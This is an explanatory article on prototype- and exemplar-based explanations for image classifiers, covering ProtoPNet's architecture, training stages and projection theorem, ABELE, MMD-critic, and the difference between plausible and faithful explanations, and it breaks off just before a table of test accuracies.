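# Prototype and exemplar explanations for image classifiers: ProtoPNet, ABELE and activation maximisation

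## What prototypes, exemplars and counterexemplars are

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, such as species of bird or the ten digits. Most classifiers in use are neural networks with millions of weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why a particular photograph got its label. One common form of explanation is the heatmap, which colours the pixels that counted most towards the decision. Other methods use pictures, which may be cut-outs from training images, newly generated images that resemble the one in question, or an image an algorithm builds from scratch to suit a class. Researchers call these pictures prototypes, exemplars or counterexemplars, but they do not all use the terms in the same way.

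Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a red bird "cardinal". Someone might ask which parts of known cardinals the bird resembles. ProtoPNet, a network that computes its class scores from such comparisons, shows the matching parts in pairs, such as the bird's crest beside a known cardinal's crest. Someone might also ask what similar image would get another label. ABELE, a method for explaining trained classifiers, generates candidates, perhaps a similar bird without the crest, which the classifier labels "tanager". Or someone might ask what input, regardless of the photograph, gets the highest possible score for "cardinal". Activation maximisation searches for that input, which may not look like a bird.

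### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional network passes small filters over an image, then over the result, and so on for many layers. Each layer's output is a feature map, a grid with a vector of numbers at every position. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), a paper on explaining networks like ProtoPNet, writes the image as an array of size $H_0 \times W_0 \times C_0$, where $C_0$ is usually 3, one for each colour channel, and the final feature map as $H_1 \times W_1 \times D$. If $H_1$ and $W_1$ are 7 and $D$ is 128, the image becomes 49 vectors of 128 numbers each. Each vector is a latent patch, and the space these vectors lie in is the network's latent space.

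The receptive field of a latent patch is the set of pixels that can affect it, and it grows with depth. One layer of 3 × 3 filters covers 3 × 3 pixels, two layers cover 5 × 5, and three cover 7 × 7. Layers that shrink the grid make it grow faster. In a deep network, the latent patch over the crest may also depend on the tail or on the branch behind the bird. People usually read a latent patch as a description of the part of the image beneath it; *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), for example, matches each grid position to a small region of the original picture. Because the receptive field can extend beyond that region, a box drawn around "the part that matched" can be too small.

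The last layer turns the network's features into one number per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 5, 3 and 1 for cardinal, tanager and finch give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the tanager logit drops from 3 to 1, the probability of cardinal rises to 0.96, although the cardinal logit is still 5. The choice between maximising the logit and maximising the probability therefore matters when an algorithm searches for the best possible cardinal, because the algorithm can raise the probability just by removing whatever looks like a tanager.

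Gradient ascent is the usual way to run that hunt. When engineers train a network, they compute how its error changes with each weight and adjust the weights. The same machinery can compute how a logit changes with each pixel. Gradient ascent holds the weights still and moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the score,

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x z_c(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and then repeats. It climbs to a nearby peak, and which peak that is depends on the starting image and on any prior, meaning any added term or constraint that favours some images over others.

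ABELE also needs an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. A 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 numbers, which the encoder reduces to far fewer. Changing the short vector slightly and decoding it gives a new image that resembles the old one. The short vectors also form a latent space, but it belongs to the autoencoder, and the classifier being explained may represent images quite differently. ProtoPNet, by contrast, makes its comparisons in the classifier's own latent space.

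### When the explanation is made, and how much it covers

In ProtoPNet and related models, the explanation is part of the classifier. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), their classification layer calculates the prediction from the presence of prototypes in the image, so the classifier cannot work without comparing the image with prototypes. This means the approach cannot explain an existing classifier of another kind. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, which introduced ABELE, point out that one has to adopt such a transparent model as the classifier, possibly with some loss of accuracy.

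ABELE explains a classifier that has already been trained. It treats the classifier as a black box, querying it with any number of images without using its internal workings, so Guidotti and colleagues could apply it to random forests (large collections of decision trees) as well as to neural networks. Activation maximisation also works on a trained model, but its usual form needs gradients, which a black box that returns only labels does not supply.

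The methods also differ in scope. ABELE explains one decision about one image, while a class prototype from activation maximisation describes a whole class without reference to any particular image. ProtoPNet combines both scopes. Its prototypical parts (learned latent vectors, each tied to a patch of a training image) stay the same for every new image, but the similarities to those parts are specific to each image.

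*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) considers explaining a single decision by searching for a class prototype close to the image in question. A term added to the search ties the prototype to a reference image $x_0$. As this tie gets stronger, the prototype approaches $x_0$ itself, until it carries no information. Montavon et al. conclude that it is more sensible to ask which features of the image make it representative of the class. Even as a description of the whole class, a single prototype is incomplete when the class contains several quite different kinds of image.

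Montavon and colleagues distinguish interpretations from explanations. An interpretation translates an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into something people can make sense of, such as an image. An explanation is the set of features in that image domain that contributed to a decision about a given example. A class prototype is therefore an interpretation, and a heatmap is an explanation. Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, object that ordinary interpretation mostly goes from something concrete, like a picture, to a more abstract meaning, and that a classifier mapping images to classes is itself interpreting them. Their objection is fair as a point about English, but the distinction is still useful for separating claims about a class from claims about a decision. ABELE's counterexemplars fit neither definition,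 because they are whole images that bear on one decision, not translations of a class or sets of features of the original image. Guidotti and colleagues call the exemplars, counterexemplars and accompanying heatmap together an explanation.

### Selected, learned and synthesised pictures

The vocabulary comes from psychology. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) describes prototype theories, in which people summarise a category's central tendency and judge a new item by how close it is to that summary. Medin and Schaffer defended the exemplar view, in which people judge a new item by its similarity to individual members they remember, without consulting any summary.

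Computer scientists borrowed these words and changed their meanings. In ABELE, exemplars are images that the decoder generates on request, not remembered items. An exemplar resembles the original image and is put in the same class by the black box, while a counterexemplar is a similar image that the black box puts in a different class. The black box determines the class, so a generated squiggle that it labels "9" is still an exemplar for a 9 even if every human reader sees a 4.

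"Prototype" is used even more broadly, so it helps to know where a given prototype came from. Some are real images that an algorithm selected from a dataset. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) introduced one such method, MMD-critic, in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*. They argue that typical examples alone rarely convey what a complicated dataset contains, so MMD-critic also returns "criticisms", which are images that the prototypes represent badly.

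MMD-critic starts from a kernel $k(x, x')$, a function that gives a high number for two similar images and a low one for two dissimilar images. Jitkrittum (2017), in journal-club slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, splits the score that a set $S$ of prototypes should maximise into two parts:

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{n|S|} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in S} k(x_i, x_j) \; - \; \frac{1}{|S|^2} \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in S} k(x_i, x_j)$$

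Here $n$ is the number of images in the dataset. The left-hand term rewards prototypes that resemble many images, and the right-hand term penalises prototypes that resemble one another. The algorithm starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the image that raises $J$ the most. Under certain conditions on the kernel, this procedure is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the best achievable $J$.

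To find criticisms, MMD-critic subtracts each remaining image's average similarity to the prototypes from its average similarity to the whole dataset. The difference is large and positive for kinds of image that are common in the data but scarce among the prototypes, and large and negative for kinds that the prototypes overrepresent. MMD-critic picks images with a large difference in either direction, favouring a varied selection. On photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes.

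Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which people assigned new animal pictures to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. Participants were right 87.5% of the time when they saw prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with the same number of randomly drawn images and 56% with a large set of raw images. The study had four participants, a number Jitkrittum listed among his questions about the paper, so the gap between 87.5% and 75% could easily be chance.

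MMD-critic does not use any classifier's decisions. For the dog pictures, Kim and colleagues measured similarity with vectors from a trained network, so that network affects which pictures count as alike. But suppose two classifiers are trained on the same bird photographs, and one relies on crests while the other relies on branches. With the same photographs and the same kernel, MMD-critic returns the same prototypes for both. It gives a sensible summary of the data, but it cannot explain either classifier.

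Other prototypes are learned. ProtoPNet's begin as vectors of 128 numbers in latent space, and training adjusts them so that they help tell the classes apart. To link each vector to an image, ProtoPNet uses projection, a training step that replaces the vector with the nearest latent patch from a training image of the prototype's class. Other methods train a decoder to generate an image from the learned vector.

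Synthesised prototypes are new images that an algorithm generates, such as the class prototypes of activation maximisation. A training photograph at least shows a real bird, whatever its role in the classifier. It is much harder to tell which features of a synthesised image come from the classifier and which come from the prior that keeps the search within reasonable-looking pictures.

### Why a convincing picture can mislead

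Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They wrote about language systems, but the definitions don't depend on language. Their worst case is an explanation that is very plausible but not at all faithful, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons displayed beside it.

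*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that an explanation can be correct about the world and still be unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way. For example, a display might explain a cardinal classification by pairing the crest in the photograph with one from the training set. Cardinals do have crests, but if the classifier responded to the bird feeder in the background, because cardinals in the training set often sat on feeders, the display is wrong about the classifier. The mistake is harder to notice because the display is right about cardinals.

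Asking people whether the pictures look right does not test whether the pictures reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need an explanation. They are just as wary of studies in which explanations help people do a task better. They imagine a system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model works.

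Every test of an explanation against the model's behaviour is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions. One proxy is to erase the part of the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the decision changes. Another is fidelity, which applies when the explanation contains a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the black box. Fidelity measures how often the two models agree, but they can give the same labels for different reasons. A third check is to scramble the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues for the principle that a method whose output stays the same has explained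 nothing about the model. MMD-critic's prototypes would fail this check if they were offered as an explanation of a classifier.

We can hold claims about image regions to a stricter standard. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a classifier in which each logit is an exact sum of terms, and each term depends only on the image patches that the explanation lists for it. This solves the receptive-field problem, because the tail cannot affect the score for the crest. The explanation still does not show whether the crest's colour or its shape produced the match.

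Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation method will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses something. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. They make no exception for models with built-in explanations. Attention mechanisms, which language models use to weight the words of their input, were considered interpretable by design until tests by several research groups cast doubt on this. By that standard, ProtoPNet's explanations need to be tested for faithfulness just as ABELE's do, even though ProtoPNet's comparisons are part of its calculation.

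## ProtoPNet: classifying birds by comparing image parts

ProtoPNet grew out of a network that compared whole images. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a classifier for handwritten digits that measures how far a new digit lies from each of 15 learned prototypes and classifies it from those distances. Three of the paper's four authors later helped build ProtoPNet, which compares parts of photographs and omits the decoder that the earlier network used to draw its prototypes.

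### Whole digits and the decoder that drew them

The digit classifier contains an autoencoder, whose encoder turns each image into a vector of 40 numbers. Each prototype is also a vector of 40 numbers, so the network can compute the squared distance between an image and a prototype by summing the squared differences between their vectors. Weighted sums of the 15 distances give ten logits, one per digit. A distance grows as the match gets worse, so the most influential weights are negative. For example, the prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the class "0", so an image far from that prototype gets a much lower logit for "0".

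Since the prototypes lie in the same latent space as the encoded images, the decoder can turn them into pictures. An arbitrary vector may well decode to a smudge, though. Li and colleagues therefore trained the network on four terms at once. Two are the classification error and the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the other two keep the prototypes close to the data:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i \|p_j - f(x_i)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j \|f(x_i) - p_j\|^2$$

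Here $f(x_i)$ is the encoding of training image $x_i$, and $p_j$ is a prototype. $R_1$ pulls every prototype towards some training image, and $R_2$ pulls every training image towards some prototype. Li and colleagues tested both terms on rendered pictures of cars seen from 11 angles. Without $R_1$, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images. When they removed $R_2$, some prototypes were nearly alike and the set did not cover the data.

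On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the network classified 99.22% of test images correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network trained in the same way. When Li and colleagues gave the prototype network an image of a 6, the three nearest prototypes were the three that look like sixes, and the network gave "6" a probability of 99.99%.

One of the 15 prototypes is harder to interpret. It looks like a 2, but its weights are −2.69 for "2", −4.14 for "8" and −4.82 for "7", so it affects the score for "7" more than the score for "2". Li and colleagues point out that it would look like a 7 with its tail hidden and like an 8 with two of its ends joined, but few people would guess this from the picture alone.

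The decoder adds further uncertainty. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the decoded prototypes lacked details such as stripes and collars. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned to rely on outlines. That may be right, but an autoencoder that compresses 784 numbers into 40 will lose fine detail whether or not the classifier uses it.

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; presented at NeurIPS 2019) reports a more basic problem with the older design, whose decoder failed to produce realistic prototype images when trained on natural photographs. ProtoPNet has no decoder. During training, it copies each prototype from a patch of a real training photograph and uses that patch as the prototype's picture. Its prototypes also represent parts of images instead of whole images, so a bird's head and wing can each have their own match.

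### From a photograph to 2,000 similarity scores

Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. They crop each photograph to the bird using the dataset's bounding boxes and resize it to 224 × 224 pixels. The photograph then passes through the convolutional layers of an existing network such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34, which start with weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Two extra layers of 1 × 1 filters then recombine the numbers at each position without mixing in neighbouring positions, and the second of these layers maps every number to between 0 and 1.

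ProtoPNet's convolutional layers output a 7 × 7 grid of latent patches, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the model. The network has ten prototypical parts for every species, 2,000 in total, and each part is a vector of the same length as a latent patch. For each photograph, it computes the squared distance between every part and every latent patch, 98,000 distances in all.

The code gets these distances from a school identity:

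$$\|\tilde z - p\|^2 = \|\tilde z\|^2 - 2\,\tilde z \cdot p + \|p\|^2$$

A programmer who posted the code on a PyTorch forum, under the heading *Similarity or distance?*, was puzzled by the middle term because the product $\tilde z \cdot p$ usually measures similarity. It does so here too, but adding the two squared lengths to the middle term gives exactly the squared distance. Only a rounding error could make the result negative, and the code replaces any negative value with zero.

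ProtoPNet next converts distances into similarities and keeps the best one for each part:

$$g_p(z) = \max_{\tilde z} \; \log \frac{\|\tilde z - p\|^2 + 1}{\|\tilde z - p\|^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The maximum runs over the 49 latent patches $\tilde z$ of the photograph. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents numerical overflow, as *This Looks Like Those* (2023) explains, since an exact match would otherwise mean dividing by zero. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) rewrites the logarithm in a form that is easier to read. With $d^2$ for the squared distance, the similarity is very nearly

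$$\log\left(1 + \frac{1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}\right).$$

The similarity score is about 0.1 at a squared distance of 10 and about 0.7 at a squared distance of 1. At smaller distances, each halving of the squared distance adds almost another 0.7, up to a maximum set by $\varepsilon$. Most of the score's range therefore separates very good matches from good ones.

Max pooling keeps only the maximum score and discards the position of the match. A part copied from a woodpecker's head gets the same score whether the matching patch is at the top or bottom of the photograph, and a second head in the photograph would not add to that score. The last layer therefore receives no information about whether the head was above the wing.

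Chen and colleagues illustrate the scores with a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. Its best match with a prototypical part from a clay-coloured sparrow's head scores 3.954, and its best match with a part from the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar species, scores 1.447. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, we can turn the formula round to recover the distances:

$$d^2 \approx \frac{1}{e^{s} - 1}$$

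For a score $s$ of 3.954 this gives about 0.02, and for 1.447 about 0.31. No similarity can exceed $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and Chen and colleagues report one of 6.499 for a red-bellied woodpecker, so $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.0015 if all their examples use the same constant. The ranges below allow for any value of $\varepsilon$ from zero to that limit.

| Part of the photograph | Prototypical part | Similarity | Squared distance |
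|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, best match | Clay-coloured sparrow's head | 3.954 | 0.018–0.020 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, best match | Brewer's sparrow's head | 1.447 | 0.31 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker, head | Red-bellied woodpecker's head | 6.499 | 0–0.0015 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker, wing | Red-bellied woodpecker's wing | 4.392 | 0.011–0.013 |

The squared distance to the Brewer's sparrow is about sixteen times the squared distance to the right species, but both are tiny. Each latent patch has at least 128 numbers between 0 and 1, so squared distances could reach 128 or more. Even the poor match is close by that standard, but the logarithm makes the two scores look far apart.

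### From similarities to a species

The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the products. It has no constant term, so a species' logit is just the sum of its weighted similarities. In the woodpecker example, the head contributes 6.499 times its weight and the wing 4.392 times its weight. With both weights at 1, their value at the start of training, the two parts add 10.891 to the red-bellied woodpecker's logit. ProtoPNet calculates the logits for the other 199 species in the same way, and in this example the correct species had the highest logit.

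The woodpecker's eight other parts also count towards the total. If each matched only as well as the Brewer's sparrow's head matched the clay-coloured sparrow, with a score of 1.447, together they would add 11.576 points, more than the head and the wing combined. Someone who sees only the two best pairs of pictures may therefore see less than half of what went into the total. A high-scoring pair also doesn't show by itself why this species won, because a rival species may have a head that matches almost as well.

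### Three stages of training

ProtoPNet is trained with only the species label of each photograph, and no labels for parts such as heads or wings. People name the parts afterwards, when they see which patches training has selected. Chen and colleagues divide the training into three stages, which they can repeat.

In the initial stage, gradient descent adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypical parts together while the last layer stays fixed. The quantity to minimise is

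$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative importance of the terms. CrsEnt is the cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. Clst is the cluster cost and Sep is the separation cost:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{p \,\in\, P_{y_i}} \; \min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - p\|^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{p \,\notin\, P_{y_i}} \; \min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - p\|^2$$

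$P_{y_i}$ is the set of ten parts that belong to the species in photograph $i$. For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the cluster cost uses the smallest distance between any of the 49 latent patches and any of the ten clay-coloured sparrow parts, and training reduces that distance. The separation cost uses the smallest distance between any patch and any of the 1,990 parts from other species, but it has a minus sign, so training increases that distance.

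The cluster cost closely resembles $R_2$ in the digit classifier, but it uses only parts of the correct species. Only the closest pairing counts, so the cost stays low even if nine of the ten parts lie far from a given photograph. This suits birds, whose feet or wings are often not visible, but it also means that the cost doesn't encourage the ten parts to differ from one another.

During this stage, each part has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. Chen and colleagues explain the negative weight as a way to make parts distinctive. If a woodpecker part also matched sparrows, it would lower the sparrows' correct logit and so raise the loss. A line of algebra shows that the −0.5 does less than this suggests. Let $S_k$ be the sum of the ten similarities for species $k$, and let $T$ be the sum of all 2,000. Then the logit is

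$$z_k = S_k - 0.5\,(T - S_k) = 1.5\,S_k - 0.5\,T.$$

$T$ is the same for every species, and adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output. The network therefore produces the same probabilities as it would with weights of 1.5 and 0. A woodpecker part that matches sparrows would raise the loss even without negative weights, because it increases the woodpecker logit on sparrow images. At this stage, the −0.5 only makes the differences between species' logits 1.5 times as large.

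The second stage is projection, which moves each part onto the nearest latent patch from its own species:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{\tilde z \,\in\, \mathcal{Z}_j} \|\tilde z - p_j\|$$

$\mathcal{Z}_j$ contains all latent patches from all training photographs of that species. Projection serves the same purpose as $R_1$ in the digit classifier, but it is stricter. $R_1$ only encourages a prototype to lie near a training image, whereas projection makes the part identical to a latent patch from a training photograph. According to the instructions for Chen, Li and colleagues' *ProtoPNet* code, training uses an enlarged set that includes altered copies of the photographs, but projection uses only the unaltered ones. The pictures that users see are therefore ordinary photographs, apart from the cropping.

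In the third stage, the convolutional layers and the parts stay fixed, and only the last layer changes. It has 400,000 weights, one for every combination of species and part, and 398,000 of them connect a part to a species it does not belong to. The fit minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the absolute size of these cross-class weights:

$$\min_{w} \; \text{CrsEnt} + \lambda \sum_{k}\,\sum_{j:\,p_j \notin P_k} |w^{(k,j)}|$$

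The problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not also a global one. The penalty drives most cross-class weights to roughly zero. Chen and colleagues wanted this because a large negative weight means assigning a bird to one species because it lacks the features of another, which is an awkward way to reason. On the initial run, the fit can remove all the negative weights without changing any probability, since by the algebra above it can change 1 to 1.5 and −0.5 to 0. Chen and colleagues report that the fit also improves accuracy.

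The penalty discourages negative weights but does not forbid them. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of part-prototype networks, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) describe ProtoPNet's final weights as constrained to be positive, which does not match Chen and colleagues' formula. The difference matters because an explanation that lists only the matches supporting a species could leave out one that counted against it.

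### Cutting out the rectangle

After projection, each part is the vector at one position in the 7 × 7 grid of one training photograph. To choose which pixels to show for it, Chen and colleagues run that photograph through the trained network and take the part's 49 similarities before max pooling. They enlarge this small map to 224 × 224 by filling in values between the grid positions. They then display the smallest rectangle of the photograph that encloses every pixel whose value is at or above the 95th percentile of the enlarged map.

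*helpers.py*, a Python file from a later project, implements the rule in a few lines. It calculates the threshold, marks the pixels that reach it, and finds the outermost rows and columns that contain a marked pixel. If a part matches strongly in two separate places, such as the head and the tail, the rectangle covers both and everything between them.

The top 5% of a 224 × 224 map is about 2,500 pixels, the area of a 50 × 50 square. One cell of the grid corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels, so the marked area covers about two and a half cells. This area is the same for every map, apart from ties, because a percentile depends only on the order of the values. The rule therefore produces a rectangle even for a photograph that barely resembles the part, and only the similarity score shows that the match is poor.

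The enlarged map contains no more information than the original 49 numbers, although interpolation makes it look smooth and precise. Researchers have since questioned whether the rectangle marks the pixels that produced the score, because each latent patch can depend on a much larger area of the image.

Chen and colleagues examined what their prototypical parts showed. For a photograph of a Florida jay, the three nearest prototypical parts all showed wings and matched the jay's wing, and for a cardinal all three showed heads. They also searched the whole dataset for the patches closest to a given part. One part's closest patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, another's were yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers, and a third's were the feet of a gull. They say this pattern is general, but they judged it by eye and give no measurement.

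When a part's nearest training patches came from a mixture of species, the part usually showed background, and Chen and colleagues can prune such parts from the network automatically. This pruning would miss background that appears with only one species. If all the photographs of one seabird showed the same kind of cliff, a cliff part's nearest patches would all come from that species, so the part would not be pruned.

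### How much projection can change a prediction

Projection moves the prototypical parts just after gradient descent has tuned them, so it might spoil the classifier. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the damage for any image the network classified correctly beforehand. Write $b$ for the position of a part before projection, $a$ for its position afterwards and $z$ for the latent patch of the image that is closest to $b$. The theorem assumes the following:

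- The patch $z$ is still the closest one after projection.
- Every class has the same number of parts, $m'$.
- Every part has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for all others.
- For some number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, every part of the correct class satisfies $\|a - b\| \le (\sqrt{1+\delta} - 1)\,\|z - b\|$ and $\|z - b\| \le \sqrt{1-\delta}$.
- For the same $\delta$, every part of an incorrect class satisfies $\|a - b\| \le \theta\,\|z - b\| - \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\theta$ is the smaller of $\sqrt{1+\delta} - 1$ and $1 - 1/\sqrt{2-\delta}$.

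The last two conditions say that projection may move a part only by some fraction of its distance to the image's nearest patch. For incorrect classes the fraction $\theta$ is never more than about a fifth. If all the conditions hold, the correct logit falls by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

and no incorrect logit rises by more than the same amount. The prediction is then certain to survive if the top two logits were at least $2\Delta_{\max}$ apart.

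The product $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ is always greater than 2 and peaks at 2.25, when $\delta$ is one half. With ten parts per class, $\Delta_{\max}$ lies between 6.9 and 8.1, so the guarantee always needs a gap of more than 13.8 logits. The model must therefore give the top species a probability at least about a million times that of the runner-up. Chen and colleagues describe such images as ones the model predicted correctly "with some confidence", which understates how confident the model must be.

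This network could plausibly produce gaps of that size. The woodpecker's head and wing alone contributed 10.891 points at the starting weights, so a bird unlike any other in the dataset might have a large enough gap. The theorem doesn't cover pairs such as the two sparrows, whose logits may well be close together, and projection is most likely to flip predictions in these cases.

The bound is also looser than necessary. $\Delta_{\max}$ would still exceed 6.9 even if projection hardly moved the parts and the logits hardly changed. A more direct estimate shrinks with the movement. If a part moves by at most a fraction $t$ of its distance to the nearest patch, the squared distance changes by a factor between $(1-t)^2$ and $(1+t)^2$, and the similarity changes by at most $-2\log(1-t)$. For a movement of 1%, this is about 0.02 per part, or 0.2 for a class with ten parts.

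Small movements are therefore much safer than the theorem suggests. But "small" is relative to the distance between the part and the patch, so when the two match well, the part can move very little. For a match as close as the woodpecker's head, with a distance of at most 0.04, the theorem's condition for the correct class would let the part move by less than 0.017. The cluster cost should help to keep movements short, but whether they are short enough depends on the trained network. This is easy to check by measuring accuracy before and after projection.

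The theorem also assumes that cross-class weights are zero, but they are −0.5 at ProtoPNet's first projection. The argument still holds there because, by the algebra from the first training stage, uniform weights of −0.5 only multiply the gaps between logits by 1.5. The required gap grows by the same factor, to more than 20.7. If training repeats the stages, the sparse fit will have given the parts unequal weights before the next projection, and the theorem will no longer apply to the network.

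### Accuracy in 2019

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks built on the same convolutional layers and trained on the same cropped photographs. The figures, published in 2019, are test accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Convolutional layers from | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
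| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary network with both VGG versions and less accurate with the other four. The standard deviations over the runs were at most 0.4 points, so most of these differences are not just luck, though there were only three runs. Chen and colleagues call the accuracies comparable, which is fair on the whole, but the best single ProtoPNet reached 80.2%, about two points below the best ordinary network at 82.3%.

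*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) independently retrained ProtoPNet and reached a similar accuracy, 78.3% after 30 epochs (passes through the training data), although the aim was only to get a reasonable model whose parts could be studied.

To get higher accuracy, Chen and colleagues added the logits of three ProtoPNets, based on VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. The combined network reached 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a network without built-in explanations that also used cropped birds. Its output is still a sum of weighted similarities, so the explanation is as exact as before, but it is three times as long, with 30 parts per species instead of ten and 6,000 in total. Averaging several ordinary networks usually raises accuracy too, so this result does not show that prototypical parts can be used without losing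 accuracy.

Cropping also affects accuracy. On full photographs, with the bird unmarked, the ProtoPNets based on VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%, each between four and six points lower than its counterpart on cropped photographs. Combined, the three reached 80.8%, while MA-CNN, a network that highlights important regions without comparing them to examples, scored 86.5% on full photographs. Cropping removes much of the background, which makes the task easier. It also makes the explanations look better, because there is less sky and foliage for a part to match.

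The results were similar on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models. Single ProtoPNets stayed within 3 percentage points of the ordinary networks, and a combination of three reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for B-CNN and 92.8% for MA-CNN. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) reports that better tuning and an angle-based similarity measure were enough to give the original ProtoPNet the best accuracy of any network of its kind on the bird dataset.

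### The network's similarity and ours

According to Elhadri and colleagues, researchers regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable because its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypical parts, and those parts reflect meaningful pieces of the data.

The design guarantees the first two. Anyone who has the 2,000 similarities and the weights of the last layer can calculate every logit by hand, and the photograph affects the result only through those similarities. Chen and colleagues contrast this with ordinary networks, where people can also find image patches that strongly activate a given filter and call them prototypes. The network doesn't use those patches in its calculation, so an explanation built from them may be unfaithful to the decision.

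Whether the parts are meaningful depends on the people who look at them. Projection guarantees that each part comes from a real photograph of the right species, but a person comparing the two patches may not find them alike, or may see a different likeness from the one that produced the similarity score. The score combines 128 or more differences into a single number, so it does not show whether the patches match in colour or in shape.

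The distances come from convolutional layers trained to separate species, and the loss has no term that rewards agreement with human perception. A network could therefore put two heads close together that look quite different to us, or put two patches far apart that we can hardly distinguish. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) reports that ordinary JPEG compression can drastically lower the similarity between patches even though a person sees little change in them.

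## Tests of ProtoPNet's explanations, on images and with people

When ProtoPNet pairs one cardinal's crest with another's, its design does not guarantee that the patches matched because both show a red crest, that the score came from the pixels inside the rectangle, or that the few pairs displayed account for the decision. Viewers are likely to assume all three. Researchers have tested these assumptions, partly by altering photographs and partly by asking people about the pictures.

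### Why two patches match

JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding detail that people hardly notice, and leaves faint traces in the picture. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann and colleagues used these traces to test whether ProtoPNet gives high similarity scores to patches that look alike to people. They picked 100 of the 200 species in the bird dataset at random, compressed those species' photographs to 20% quality and left the rest unchanged. They then trained three ProtoPNets on the resulting dataset, with convolutional layers from ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19. Similar differences in compression could arise by accident in a dataset whose photographs came from several sources.

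Hoffmann and colleagues took compressed test photographs that the network classified correctly and noted which prototypical part had the highest similarity score for each. In their examples, the same part's score fell sharply when they gave the network the uncompressed original, although a person sees the same bird in both versions. The ranking of the parts changed too. When they plotted the 75 highest scores for single photographs, the parts that ranked highest for the compressed version generally did not rank highest for the original. A user would therefore get different pairs of pictures as the explanation for what looks like the same photograph.

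Test accuracy, in per cent, gives a better idea of how much the networks depended on the traces:

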